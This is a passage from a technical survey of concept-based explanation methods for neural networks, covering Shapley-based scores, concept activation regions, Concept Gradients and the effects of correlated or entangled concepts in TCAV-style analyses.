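Long lists also take a lot of computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of players grows. Four concepts have 16 subsets, ten have 1,024, and the 53 animal concepts have about 9 × 10¹⁵. ConceptSHAP takes more computation than most uses of the Shapley value because its definition requires a separate trained map for each subset, not just a pass through the network. Kumar and Ahuja limited their search to 100 concepts for this reason, even with KernelSHAP. An analyst with a short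 list of named concepts can compute the values exactly.

### Scores for single predictions

To explain one prediction, an analyst can keep the Shapley formula but let u(S) be the network's output for that input when only the concepts in S are present. This requires no learned map, but the analyst must decide how to remove a concept from the input.

In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) score concepts by removing pieces of the picture, a method called Neighbor Shapley. They cut the pictures of a class into segments, group similar segments into 20 concepts, and treat the segments of one picture as the players. A segment's contribution is the change in the class logit when it joins a group of other segments. A picture has over a hundred segments, so they assume that a segment interacts only with its neighbours, which are the adjacent segments and those of the same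 concept. They sample five neighbours and compute the Shapley value within that group, which reduces the number of subsets from 2ⁿ for n segments to about 2⁵. A concept's score for the class is the average Shapley value of all its segments.

The scores can differ between pictures. In one photograph of a jeep, the front window was the most important concept, scoring 0.49. In another, where the window was out of sight, the body of the jeep ranked first.

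Li and colleagues tested the rankings on 20 ImageNet classes with Inception V3, by removing the top concepts from the pictures or by showing only those concepts:

| Method | Accuracy without the top concept | Accuracy without the top five | Accuracy with only the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, which ranks by TCAV score | 61% | 18% | 49% |
| Removing one segment at a time | 35% | 8% | 61% |
| Shapley values from random sampling | 34% | 6% | 63% |
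| Neighbor Shapley | 34% | 5% | 68% |

Neighbor Shapley did best, but most of its advantage over ACE comes simply from removing segments, since removing them one at a time does nearly as well. The test also removes segments, which favours methods that do the same. Neighbor Shapley doesn't use concept directions, so it scores regions of a picture and can't score a concept such as "striped" that has no region of its own.

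The pixels that replace a removed region can distort the Shapley values. *LCE* (2024) computes Shapley values for regions of ultrasound scans, where blacking out a region makes it look like a benign tumour. The network diagnosed a completely black image as benign with 96% probability. Removing evidence by blacking it out can therefore raise the "benign" score, so the Shapley values do not reliably measure each region's contribution. The axioms still hold, because they concern only how to divide u.

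*C-SHAP for time series* (2025) extends the idea to time series by treating high-level concepts in a signal as the players. It masks a concept by replacing it with an uninformative value, which is easiest when the model receives each concept through its own input channel. For images, WWW also approximates Shapley values, but *CE-FAM* (2025) notes that this approach limits WWW to concepts in one late block of ResNet-50.

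*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) applies the approach to language models. The players are the concepts in one prompt, and u(S) is the cosine similarity between a target text and the model's response to a prompt with only the concepts in S. The target can be the model's original response, a reference text or a quality such as a particular sentiment. A word's value can therefore be high for one target and low for another.

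## Concepts that are not linearly separable

A CAV is one direction for all inputs, and some concepts have no such direction. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, the examples fall into four tight clusters of equal size, and the rest of the network outputs the product a₁a₂:

| Activation | Shows the concept? | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 1 | (−1, −1) |
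| (1, −1) | no | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | no | −1 | (1, −1) |

The output is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so the network depends on the concept completely. But the concept set and the reference set both have an average activation of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and has no direction. An SVM or a logistic regression also ends up with zero weights, because the effects of the four clusters cancel out. Real clusters are never perfectly balanced, so an analyst would still get a CAV, but its direction would depend on chance differences in the sample.

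A better choice of direction would not help. The sensitivity along any v = (v₁, v₂) is v₁ + v₂ in the cluster at (1, 1) and −(v₁ + v₂) in the cluster at (−1, −1). Unless v is orthogonal to (1, 1), which makes both sensitivities zero, one is positive and the other negative, so the TCAV score on the concept examples is 0.5, which looks neutral.

A histogram of the sensitivities would show two groups with opposite signs, because a step along (1, 1) strengthens the concept for an input at (1, 1) and weakens it for an input at (−1, −1). The derivative correctly shows that the output falls in the second case. Opposite signs normally mean that the concept raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others, but that interpretation is wrong here because it assumes that the step strengthens the concept for every input.

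*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how a trained network could represent a concept in a way that is not linearly separable. In a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras, only a linear layer follows the last hidden layer, so training pushes the hidden layer to make the four classes linearly separable. It does not push the hidden layer to make striped animals linearly separable from plain ones. If tigers and zebras land at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, the network can tell all four animals apart, but no straight line divides the striped animals from the plain ones.

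This arrangement depends on having few dimensions. If the four clusters are tight and their centres do not lie in a common plane, a flat boundary can divide them into any two groups. The same is true of 200 tight clusters in a layer with thousands of activations, unless their centres happen to lie in a flat subspace of fewer than 199 dimensions. The problem is therefore most likely in narrow layers, or where a concept varies within a class and the clusters are wide.

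### What the classifier's accuracy can reveal

In the four-cluster example, a straight line can put at most three clusters on the correct side, so no linear classifier can exceed 75% accuracy. Low accuracy means the CAV may not represent the concept. This can happen because the concept isn't linearly separable, the layer doesn't encode it, or there are too few examples. To distinguish these causes, the analyst can fit a nonlinear classifier to the same examples. If it does much better than the linear one on new examples, the layer encodes the concept in a form that a flat boundary cannot capture.

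The test of whether a concept is linearly separable is a classifier's accuracy on new examples, not on its training examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts tested.

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) used accuracy to decide where TCAV was applicable. Their networks use a machine's vibrations to classify a bearing as healthy or as having a fault in its inner or outer ring. Each time a ball rolls over a defect, it causes a short burst of vibration, and the bursts repeat at a frequency that engineers can calculate from the bearing's geometry and speed. They simulated 200 signals with this frequency as the concept set and 200 with random frequencies as the reference set.

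A linear classifier could reliably tell the two sets apart in only two of the five types of network, ResNet and DenseNet. The team left the other three out of the TCAV analysis, but on one collection of recordings all five detected faults with high accuracy. The three excluded networks may have used the frequency nonlinearly, or they may have relied on something else. The linear classifier's accuracy could be low in either case, so low accuracy isn't evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

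*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) contains a more extreme case. In one task, a network sees two pictures of three coloured shapes each, and the label depends on whether both follow the same pattern, such as "all the colours are different". A network built on the image model CLIP predicted the label almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99. When the researchers used TCAV to read the individual shapes and colours from its activations, the F1 score was 0.32, roughly what guessing among three equally common values would give. The network must use some information about shapes and colours, because nothing else determines the label. The researchers warn that TCAV can add noise to the concepts it extracts, so the low score need not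 mean the information is missing.

High accuracy in a concept classifier does not show that the network uses the concept. On recordings of artificially damaged bearings, Decker and colleagues could separate the frequency concept in both ResNet and DenseNet, but most of the TCAV scores were around or clearly below 0.5. They conclude that the networks encoded the concept but relied on other patterns. That is plausible for the scores near 0.5, but a score far below 0.5 could also mean that the concept lowers the output. They also computed the scores just before the final layer. If that layer is linear, their averages over ten CAVs only show how often the CAVs agreed on the sign of the derivative.

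### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They assume that a concept is smooth, meaning that the activation space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and that nearby points in a densely populated area fall in the same region. The first region, called the concept activation region (CAR), can be curved and can consist of several separate pieces. Linear separability is the special case in which a flat boundary divides the two regions.

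To decide which points are "nearby", they use a kernel, a function κ(a, a′) that is large when two activations are close. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

κ(a, a′) = exp(−γ²‖a − a′‖²),

where γ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. The concept density at a point a is its average closeness to the concept set minus its average closeness to the reference set:

ρ(a) = (1/n) Σ κ(a, concept example) − (1/n) Σ κ(a, reference example),

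with n examples in each set. In the four-cluster example with γ = 1, the density is 0.48 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −0.48 at the other two corners. Its sign therefore classifies every cluster correctly.

Calculating the density requires comparing each new point with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar find the region by fitting an SVM that uses the same kernel but needs only the support vectors. The SVM places a in the region if Σᵢ αᵢtᵢκ(a, aᵢ) + b is positive, where tᵢ is again +1 for concept examples and −1 for reference examples. With the linear kernel κ(a, a′) = a · a′, this is the ordinary linear SVM, and the density becomes a · (m_c − m_r), whose gradient is the difference of means.

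They prove that rotating or shifting the activation space does not change the results if the kernel depends only on distance, as the Gaussian kernel does. But changing the units of a single activation changes the distances, so it can change the region.

The score for a class, called TCAR, is the share of the class's inputs whose activations lie in the region:

TCAR = |{x ∈ X : a(x) ∈ CAR}| / |X|.

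This formula looks like the TCAV score, but it contains no logit and no derivative. Replacing all the later layers with ones that always output zero would leave every TCAR score unchanged. TCAR measures how much a class and a concept overlap in one layer. It can show that the layer places most zebras among striped things, but not that the zebra logit depends on stripes. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing CARs as nonlinear concept detection combined with a study of how concepts and classes are associated, and TCAV as a test of the class score's sensitivity.

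### How well the regions work

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested CARs on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. The concepts included "loop" for digits, types of abnormal heartbeat defined by cardiologists, and 112 visual attributes of birds, such as wing colour. They used 200 examples in each set and measured accuracy on new examples.

The kernel classifiers were clearly more accurate than the linear ones, especially in the later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the number of dimensions, since linear separation gets harder as a layer narrows. Their digit network is an extreme case, with only five activations in its last hidden layer for ten digits. The advantage can be small in wider layers. In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the birds, the kernel classifiers averaged 89% and the linear ones 87%, each with a margin of about one point.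 This comparison is the most relevant for analysts of large image networks, and it suggests that a flat boundary separates many concepts in that layer nearly as well.

They next compared the class scores at the last hidden layer with the true share of each class's examples that show the concept, according to human labels. These are the correlations:

| Data | Activations in the layer | TCAR | TCAV |
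|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 32 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 2,048 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings and failed to link the digit 2 with curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the true association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does.

TCAR does better in this comparison, but the comparison almost guarantees that result. A perfect concept classifier would place exactly the right examples in the region, so TCAR would equal the true share in any network that encodes the concept, whether or not the network uses it. TCAV instead estimates how the class prediction responds to the concept. A network that recognises crows by their beaks should get a neutral TCAV score for black wings, and this test would count that score as an error. The TCAV score for yellow wings is harder to justify, although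 the derivative could still be positive, because a network can respond to a feature that its training examples of the class never had.

A robustness test supports the same conclusion. Crabbé and van der Schaar altered the digit images slightly, choosing the changes that would shift the network's prediction as far as possible. When they altered every test image, the correlation between TCAR and the true shares fell only from 0.99 to 0.90. They present this stability as a strength, which it is for detecting concepts. It is less desirable for explaining predictions, because the score hardly reacts to changes designed to affect the prediction.

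Crabbé and van der Schaar's largest example is a network that predicts whether a man will die of prostate cancer, trained on most of a cohort of 171,942 patients. Doctors grade the disease from 1 to 5. The network never received the grade, but classifiers could recover each grade from its last hidden layer with 90 to 100% accuracy, and the higher grades overlapped more with the patients who died. They describe this as the network rediscovering the grading system.

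"Encoding" would be a safer word, because the grade is a simple function of two tumour scores in the network's input (grade 2, for instance, means a primary score of 3 and a secondary score of 4). Running the same classifiers on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from training. This example also used a linear kernel, so the region was a half-space and a CAV would have been available.

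### A derivative from the density

The appendix to Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper defines a conceptual sensitivity that again uses the model's output. The gradient of the concept density, ∇ρ(a), points in the direction in which the density rises fastest at a, so they call it a local concept activation vector. The sensitivity is the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the output, and the vector's direction can differ from one input to the next.

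This version gets the four-cluster example right. With γ = 1, the density gradient is about (0.036, 0.036) at (1, 1) and (−0.036, −0.036) at (−1, −1). The dot product with the network's gradient is 0.07 in both cases, so all the concept examples have positive sensitivity.

A weakness of the density is that it peaks near the examples, so a step along its gradient makes an activation more like the typical concept example, which does not always make the concept stronger. At (2, 2), the output is 4 and still rises with distance from the origin, but the density gradient points back towards the cluster at (1, 1), so the sensitivity is −0.54. The Gaussian kernel also makes the gradient almost vanish far from all the examples. The paper's main experiments do not test this derivative.

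### Concept Gradients

In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) learn the strength of the concept as a function c(a) of the activation a, and take the derivative of the output with respect to that strength. c can be any differentiable function, and is usually a neural network trained to predict the concept.

If the layer has a single activation, the chain rule gives the answer directly:

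dy/dc = (dy/da) / (dc/da),

where y is the output and dc/da must not be zero. Suppose c = a² and y = a⁴. At a = 1, the two slopes are 4 and 2, and at a = −1 they are −4 and −2. Their ratio is 2 at both points, which is correct because y = c². A fixed direction would give a positive sensitivity at one point and a negative one at the other.

With many activations, there are many ways to strengthen the concept. To raise c by a small amount δ, a step Δa only has to satisfy ∇c · Δa = δ, and adding any movement at right angles to ∇c makes no difference to c. Bai and colleagues give the example of changing the colour in a picture, which one can do with or without also changing a shape. They choose the shortest step, since it leaves out everything the change in concept doesn't need:

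Δa = δ∇c / ‖∇c‖².

This step changes the output by ∇h · Δa. Dividing by δ gives the Concept Gradient for a single concept:

CG = (∇c · ∇h) / ‖∇c‖².

If the output depends on the activation only through the concept, the choice of step doesn't matter. We can then write h(a) = p(c(a)), so ∇h = p′(c)∇c, and CG equals p′(c) exactly. The four-cluster network is such a case. Its output is a₁a₂ and the concept is c = a₁a₂, so the two gradients are the same and CG is 1 at every input. (The exception is the point (0, 0), where both gradients are zero and CG is undefined.)

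For a linear concept c(a) = w · a + b, the gradient is w everywhere, and

CG = (w · ∇h) / ‖w‖² = S / ‖w‖,

where S is the ordinary conceptual sensitivity. Dividing by the length of w does not change the sign. The revised paper, by Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Gradients*, defines a class score as the share of inputs with a positive CG, and for a linear concept this is identical to the TCAV score.

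The division matters when we compare the sizes of effects. For example, if a layer has y = 10a₁ + a₂ and the concepts are c₁ = 100a₁ and c₂ = a₂, then y = 0.1c₁ + c₂, so a unit of c₂ has ten times the effect of a unit of c₁. CG correctly gives 0.1 for c₁ and 1 for c₂. The conceptual sensitivities are 10 and 1, which reverses the order, because they measure the change in output per unit of distance in activation space.

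CG does not solve the problem of distractors. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, one network outputs only the brightness. CG should be 0 for this network, but it is −1/2 if the analyst uses the perfect decoder of stripes, a₁ − a₂, as c(a). The conceptual sensitivity was wrong for the same reason. A concept function can therefore predict the concept without error and still give the wrong derivative, unless the output depends only on the concept.

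### Several concepts at once

An analyst with m concepts can compute CG for each one separately or for all of them jointly. For the joint version, let C be the matrix whose columns are the gradients ∇c₁ to ∇c_m. The joint scores are

CG = C†∇h,

where C† is the pseudo-inverse of C. It equals (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ when no concept's gradient is a combination of the others, and for a single concept it reduces to ∇cᵀ / ‖∇c‖², as above. The joint scores are the weights for which the weighted sum of concept gradients comes closest to the gradient of the output.

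The separate and joint scores can differ enormously. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with y = x₀ + x₁ and the two overlapping concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The output's gradient is (1, 1), and the concepts' gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The separate scores are

c₀: 1 / 1 = 1, and c₁: (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.01) = 1.09.

The paper's appendix prints 1.01 for the second score, but its formula gives 1.09. The joint scores are the weights on c₀ and c₁ that reproduce the output. They are −9 and 10, because −9c₀ + 10c₁ = −9x₀ + 10x₀ + x₁ = x₀ + x₁.

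The −9 is correct, but it measures an unusual quantity, the effect of raising c₀ by one unit while holding c₁ fixed. Raising x₀ by 1 would also raise c₁ by 1, so x₁ has to fall by 10 to compensate, and the output changes by 1 − 10 = −9. The separate score lets the second concept change along with the first. Similarly, the coefficients of correlated predictors in multiple regression can become large and take opposite signs. Separate scores are usually more useful for finding out whether two similar concepts push the output up or down, but they double-count whatever the concepts share.

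### Training the concept model

When the analyst has only examples of the concept, the function c(a) has to come from training, and many functions can predict the concept equally well. Bai and colleagues start from a copy of the network they want to explain, so that the concept model reads the activations in a similar way. Their procedure also selects the layer:

1. Copy the network, give the copy outputs for the concepts, and freeze its weights.
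2. Unfreeze the last layer, train it to predict the concepts and measure its accuracy on held-out examples.
3. Unfreeze the layer before it as well, and train and measure again.
4. Stop when the accuracy no longer improves, and compute CG on the activations that enter the unfrozen part.

The aim is to find the latest layer that still contains all the information about the concept, because later layers have discarded some of it. Earlier layers contain redundant information, so the concept model and the original network may rely on different parts of the activation. Their gradients may then not align, even if both respond to the same concept. In the 2023 experiments, training more layers improved the concept predictions but did not always improve the concept scores, which were best at the last hidden layer.

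An experiment in the 2022 appendix shows how much CG's results depend on these choices. The team explained bird classifiers with concept models of the same or a different architecture, computing CG at the input pixels because different architectures share no other layer. They measured recall@30, which reflects how well a method's 30 highest-ranked attributes match the ones people had labelled. Recall@30 ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 with the same architecture and from 0.49 to 0.62 with a different one. For one network, starting the concept model from general-purpose image weights instead of the bird classifier's own weights lowered recall@30 from 0.87 to 0.58, while the concept model's accuracy fell much less, from 97% to 92%.

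Bai and colleagues sensibly present this as a reason to make the concept model similar to the network. But it also means that CG depends on the concept model as well as on the network and the concept. Two concept models that are both more than 90% accurate can give quite different explanations of the same classifier. Similarity may even create some of the agreement, since two networks that started from the same weights are likely to have similar gradients whether or not the concept raises the class score.

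### The sine test

Bai and colleagues first tested CG where the true derivative is known. The inputs x₀ and x₁ range from −1.65 to 1.65, and

c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀), c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁), y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁.

The correct derivatives are therefore 0.3633 and 0.2271 at every input. They trained one network with four hidden layers to predict y, and one for each concept. They then compared CG with the conceptual sensitivities at three hidden layers.

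| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| CAV, first layer | 0.0564 | 0.24 |
| CAV, second layer | 0.0347 | 0.19 |
| CAV, third layer | 0.0663 | 0.26 |
| CG | 0.0036 | 0.06 |

CG recovers the derivatives fairly well, while the errors of the CAVs are about as large as the derivatives. Both concepts are linearly separable, although the paper concludes that linear separability fails even in this simple setting. The largest angle inside a sine is 0.9198 × 1.65 = 1.52, just short of π/2, so both sines rise over the whole range of inputs. A straight boundary in the inputs can therefore separate high values of either concept from low ones perfectly. The setting instead violates the assumption that the concept rises at a constant rate.

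The comparison also puts CAVs at a disadvantage because of the units. We have no reason to expect a conceptual sensitivity to equal 0.3633, even when the CAV points in exactly the right direction. A test of signs or rankings would have been fairer.

The example also suggests that CG can be unreliable where a concept levels off. At the edge of the range, the slope of c₁ is only about a twentieth of its slope at the centre. Because CG divides by the squared length of the concept's gradient, a small error in either gradient there can become a large error in the score.

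### The bird attributes

The main test uses CUB, the collection of bird photographs, with 200 species and 112 labelled attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by score and measured recall. A random ranking would have a recall@30 of about 0.3. The two versions of the paper report very different results:

| Network | TCAV, 2022 | CG, 2022 | TCAV, 2023 | CG, 2023 |
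|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

In the introduction of the 2022 version, Bai and colleagues state that CG's best recall@30 is 6% higher than CAV's. The table in that version shows a gap of 25 points for Inception V3 and VGG16 and 36 for ResNet-50, so the 6% must be a mistake or refer to other results. The claims in the 2023 version are consistent with the results. The claimed average gain of 21.7% for whole classes matches the last two columns of the table if we read it as percentage points. They claim a gain of 7.9% for single pictures, where CG scored 0.61 to 0.64 and CAVs scored 0.53 to 0.56.

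The definition of recall in the 2023 version is less clear. The printed formula divides the number of correct attributes among the top k by k. The 2022 version says that a picture has 30 to 40 positive attributes, which would limit the score for k = 50 to 0.8. The 2023 table contains values up to 0.96, so they must have been calculated in some other way.

In the 2022 experiment, recall@30 on Inception V3 was 0.98 with separate scores and 0.31 with joint scores, which is no better than a random ranking. Other ways of scaling the separate scores, including TCAV's, also gave 0.98. The improvement over CAVs must therefore come from the nonlinear concept model, not from dividing by the squared length of the gradient.

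Bai and colleagues infer that separate scores agree better with human judgement. But the labels record which attributes a bird has, not which ones the classifier uses. The joint scores are probably unstable with 112 overlapping attributes, as in the example with −9 and 10, but low recall alone doesn't show that they describe the network incorrectly.

The same objection applies to the comparison with TCAV. Suppose a network recognises crows only by their beaks. Crows also have black wings, so a method that wrongly gives "black wings" a high score for crows gets higher recall than one that correctly gives it a low score. An attribute detector that made no use of the classifier could do very well on this test.

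The 2022 experiment made this problem worse because every picture of a species received the same attribute labels. A concept model could then predict "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak, since all crows had that label. The model started as a copy of the bird classifier, so it could already recognise species well. Its gradient for "black wings" and the classifier's gradient for "crow" would both point towards the features of crows. CG would therefore be high even if the classifier did not use the wings. The recall of 0.98 is good evidence that CG finds the attributes that go with a species, but weak evidence that the classifier relies on them.

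### A medical example and later use

In the 2022 version, Bai and colleagues also explained a network that predicts death after a heart attack from the medical records of 1,700 patients. The concepts were complications, such as heart failure, and a second model predicted them from the same records. A repeat heart attack had the highest score (3.47), followed by chronic heart failure (3.27), and angina after the heart attack had the lowest (−1.40). The team found that this ranking largely agreed with sentences from medical papers.

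The agreement is loose, since rupture of the heart muscle, which the quoted paper calls usually fatal, ranks fourth with 1.62, behind an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of death by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. The quoted sentences describe how dangerous the complications are for patients in general. A network could predict deaths without giving them that order of importance, so this comparison is again a test of plausibility.

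Independent tests of CG are hard to find. Decker and colleagues cite CG and CARs as variations of TCAV but use only TCAV, although three of their five networks violated its main assumption. Feng and colleagues mention CG in a side note as a way to relax linearity, but they also analyse only TCAV. The evidence for CG therefore comes mostly from its derivation and its inventors' own experiments.

A more convincing test would use networks whose reliance on a concept is known, like the cartoon-bird classifiers of Pahde and colleagues. It would need both concepts that a flat boundary can't separate and concepts that the layer encodes but the network doesn't use. A good method should score the first group high and the second near zero, whereas on the recall test with real birds, a method does better by scoring both high.

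A simpler option for an analyst who suspects several clusters is to fit one CAV per cluster. In the four-cluster example, subtracting the average of the reference set from the concept examples at (1, 1) gives the direction (1, 1), and doing the same for those at (−1, −1) gives (−1, −1). The sensitivity along each direction is positive for inputs in its own cluster. For the striped animals, the analyst would fit one CAV to striped tigers and another to striped zebras, and use each only for that animal. Each CAV then has fewer examples, and it may point towards tigers or zebras in general as much as towards their stripes.

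## Correlated concepts and confounded examples

An analyst who collects pictures of striped things may end up with mostly outdoor photos of zebras and tigers. The concept set then shows grass as well as stripes, and a CAV fitted to it will usually point partly towards grass. A network that uses only grass can then get a high TCAV score for stripes.

### Stripes and grass

For example, a layer could have two activations. The first is 1 if the picture shows stripes and 0 otherwise, and the second is the same for grass. Grass appears in 80% of the striped pictures and 10% of the reference pictures. The logit equals the second activation, so it depends only on whether the picture shows grass.

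The average activation is (1, 0.8) in the concept set and (0, 0.1) in the reference set. The difference of means is (1, 0.7), or (0.82, 0.57) after scaling to length one. Since the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere, the sensitivity to "stripes" is 0.57 for every input and the TCAV score is 1, although the true effect is zero. The sensitivity can also have the wrong sign. If the logit were a₁ − 2a₂, stripes would raise it, but the sensitivity would be 0.82 − 1.15 = −0.33.

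The usual checks don't detect this error. The two sets are easy to separate, the score is the same for every reference set drawn from the same pool, and it would be significant in a t-test against 0.5. Adding more pictures only brings the estimate closer to (1, 0.7).

The value 0.57 does correctly describe what happens when an activation moves towards the typical striped picture, grass included. But an analyst usually wants the effect of stripes with the grass held fixed. (Separate and joint Concept Gradients differ in the same way.)

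A classifier can avoid the error here because the label can be predicted from the first activation alone. A linear SVM with a weak penalty finds the direction (1, 0), along which the sensitivity is 0. The opposite happened in the earlier example, where brightness varied independently of stripes and the classifier was wrong.

The classifier loses this advantage if the first activation is noisy, because grass then becomes a useful clue to the label. Fisher's linear discriminant quantifies this effect. The two activations vary independently within each set, so each activation's weight is its difference in means divided by its variance within the sets. For grass, that variance is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.125, which gives a weight of 0.7 / 0.125 = 5.6. For stripes, the weight is 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

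| Noise in the stripes activation (σ) | Weights | Sensitivity to "stripes" | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) after scaling | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (100, 5.6) | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.2 | (25, 5.6) | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (4, 5.6) | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 5.6) | 0.98 | 1 |

Once σ exceeds about 0.35, the discriminant points further towards grass than the difference of means does. Even a little noise changes the TCAV score from 0 to 1, because the score depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives.

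### Entanglement inside the network

In the grass example, the pictures cause the problem, since the layer itself represents stripes and grass separately. A network can also represent two concepts in overlapping directions because they occurred together in its training data, and then better example pictures may not separate them. Nicolson and colleagues call this problem entanglement, and define a CAV as entangled with a second concept if every example of that concept has a larger dot product with the CAV than every example without it. In practice, they measure the average cosine similarity between the CAVs of two concepts, using different reference sets for the two.

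Elements is a program that draws pictures of four simple objects and lets researchers control which concepts occur together. Each object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and a random size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and a picture can belong to several. Because there is a class for every combination of two or three properties, a network needs all the properties to classify accurately. The main network reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures.

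Networks were trained on three versions of a dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity with the first version and a small one with the second. With the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

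The small overlap in the second network was enough to change the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high at several layers of the first network, but in the second "red" scored high too. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading. The second network recognised the class in all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so they think it is unlikely to rely on red.

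This argument is weaker than it looks because a red object is always a triangle in the second version, so redness is evidence for the class. The network could add a little to the logit for red objects and still classify every picture correctly. An intervention, such as recolouring a red striped triangle and comparing the logits, would test this more directly.

They also found that the CAVs of mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and green, tend to have negative similarity. They attribute this to the network, where the direction for "red" also means "not green" and "not blue". But the reference set can produce the same pattern on its own. Suppose a layer has one activation for each of three colours, the colours are equally common in the reference set, and we compute each CAV as a difference of means. The CAV for "red" is then (1, 0, 0) − (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its cosine similarity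 with the CAV for "green" is −0.5, even though the layer represents the colours in perpendicular directions. With k colours the similarity is −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for six. This fits the finding that the negative similarities were weaker in a version of Elements with more colours and shapes.

Similarities between CAVs can also expose poor example sets. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity to "hedge" arose because many of the example pictures of hedges also showed a road or path.

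### Differences between layers

A CAV belongs to one layer, and CAVs for the same concept at two layers may not mean the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if a step along the first has the same effect on the network as a step along the second. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers. Consistency then requires

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation a.

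Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives f′(a + v₁) = f′(a), so the slope of f must be the same after the activation moves by v₁. This holds if f is linear, or linear plus a function with period v₁. It fails for max(0, a), a common building block of modern networks. Increasing a by 1 raises the output by 1 when starting from a = 2 but has no effect when starting from a = −2.

In the ResNet-50, even a later-layer vector optimised to match a "striped" CAV from an earlier layer did not match it exactly. An ordinary "striped" CAV from the later layer matched the earlier one less well, but better than a random CAV did.

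Exact consistency is more than TCAV needs, since two layers give the same verdict as long as their scores fall on the same side of the random average. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also define

layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers whose score is above the random average) − 1|,

which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for 96 pairs of a concept and a class in the last layers of the ResNet-50. If the signs at eight layers were independent coin flips, the average would be about 0.27, so the layers usually agree. But the consistency was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the pairs on Elements and 14% on ImageNet. With eight layers, 0.5 means that six point one way and two the other.

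Such conflicts can occur even when the classifiers are accurate. On Elements, the score of "cross" for the class "solid red squares" suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. This may be because the layers represent different aspects of a concept. Images generated to match the CAVs for "car" contained box-like shapes for early layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

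### Differences between positions

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate weight for each channel at each position in the layer's grid, so it can represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the weights back into the grid and compute the length of the weight vector at each position, called the spatial norm. Where the norm is close to zero, the gradient at that position has almost no influence on the sensitivity.

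CAVs trained on pictures with stripes only on the left had large norms mainly on the left. When the stripes could be anywhere, each CAV's norms were still uneven, in a pattern that changed with the reference set, but the average over 30 CAVs was nearly uniform. A score from one CAV may therefore give some positions more weight than others by chance.

A concept's position in the image can also affect its TCAV score. The team trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while CAVs for the same concepts on the right often had scores that did not differ significantly from chance. An analyst can use such pairs of CAVs to test whether a network's sensitivity to a concept depends on where it appears. A vision transformer showed the same effect, but more weakly.

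### A melanoma classifier

To try these checks on a realistic problem, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in skin images. They tested twelve concepts that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular streaks, and three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept set had 70 images.

With random reference images, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Reference images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised their accuracy to 60–75%, while the classifiers for the shortcuts reached 80–90%. The TCAV scores for the medical concepts looked convincing with either reference set, because many agreed across layers and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect.

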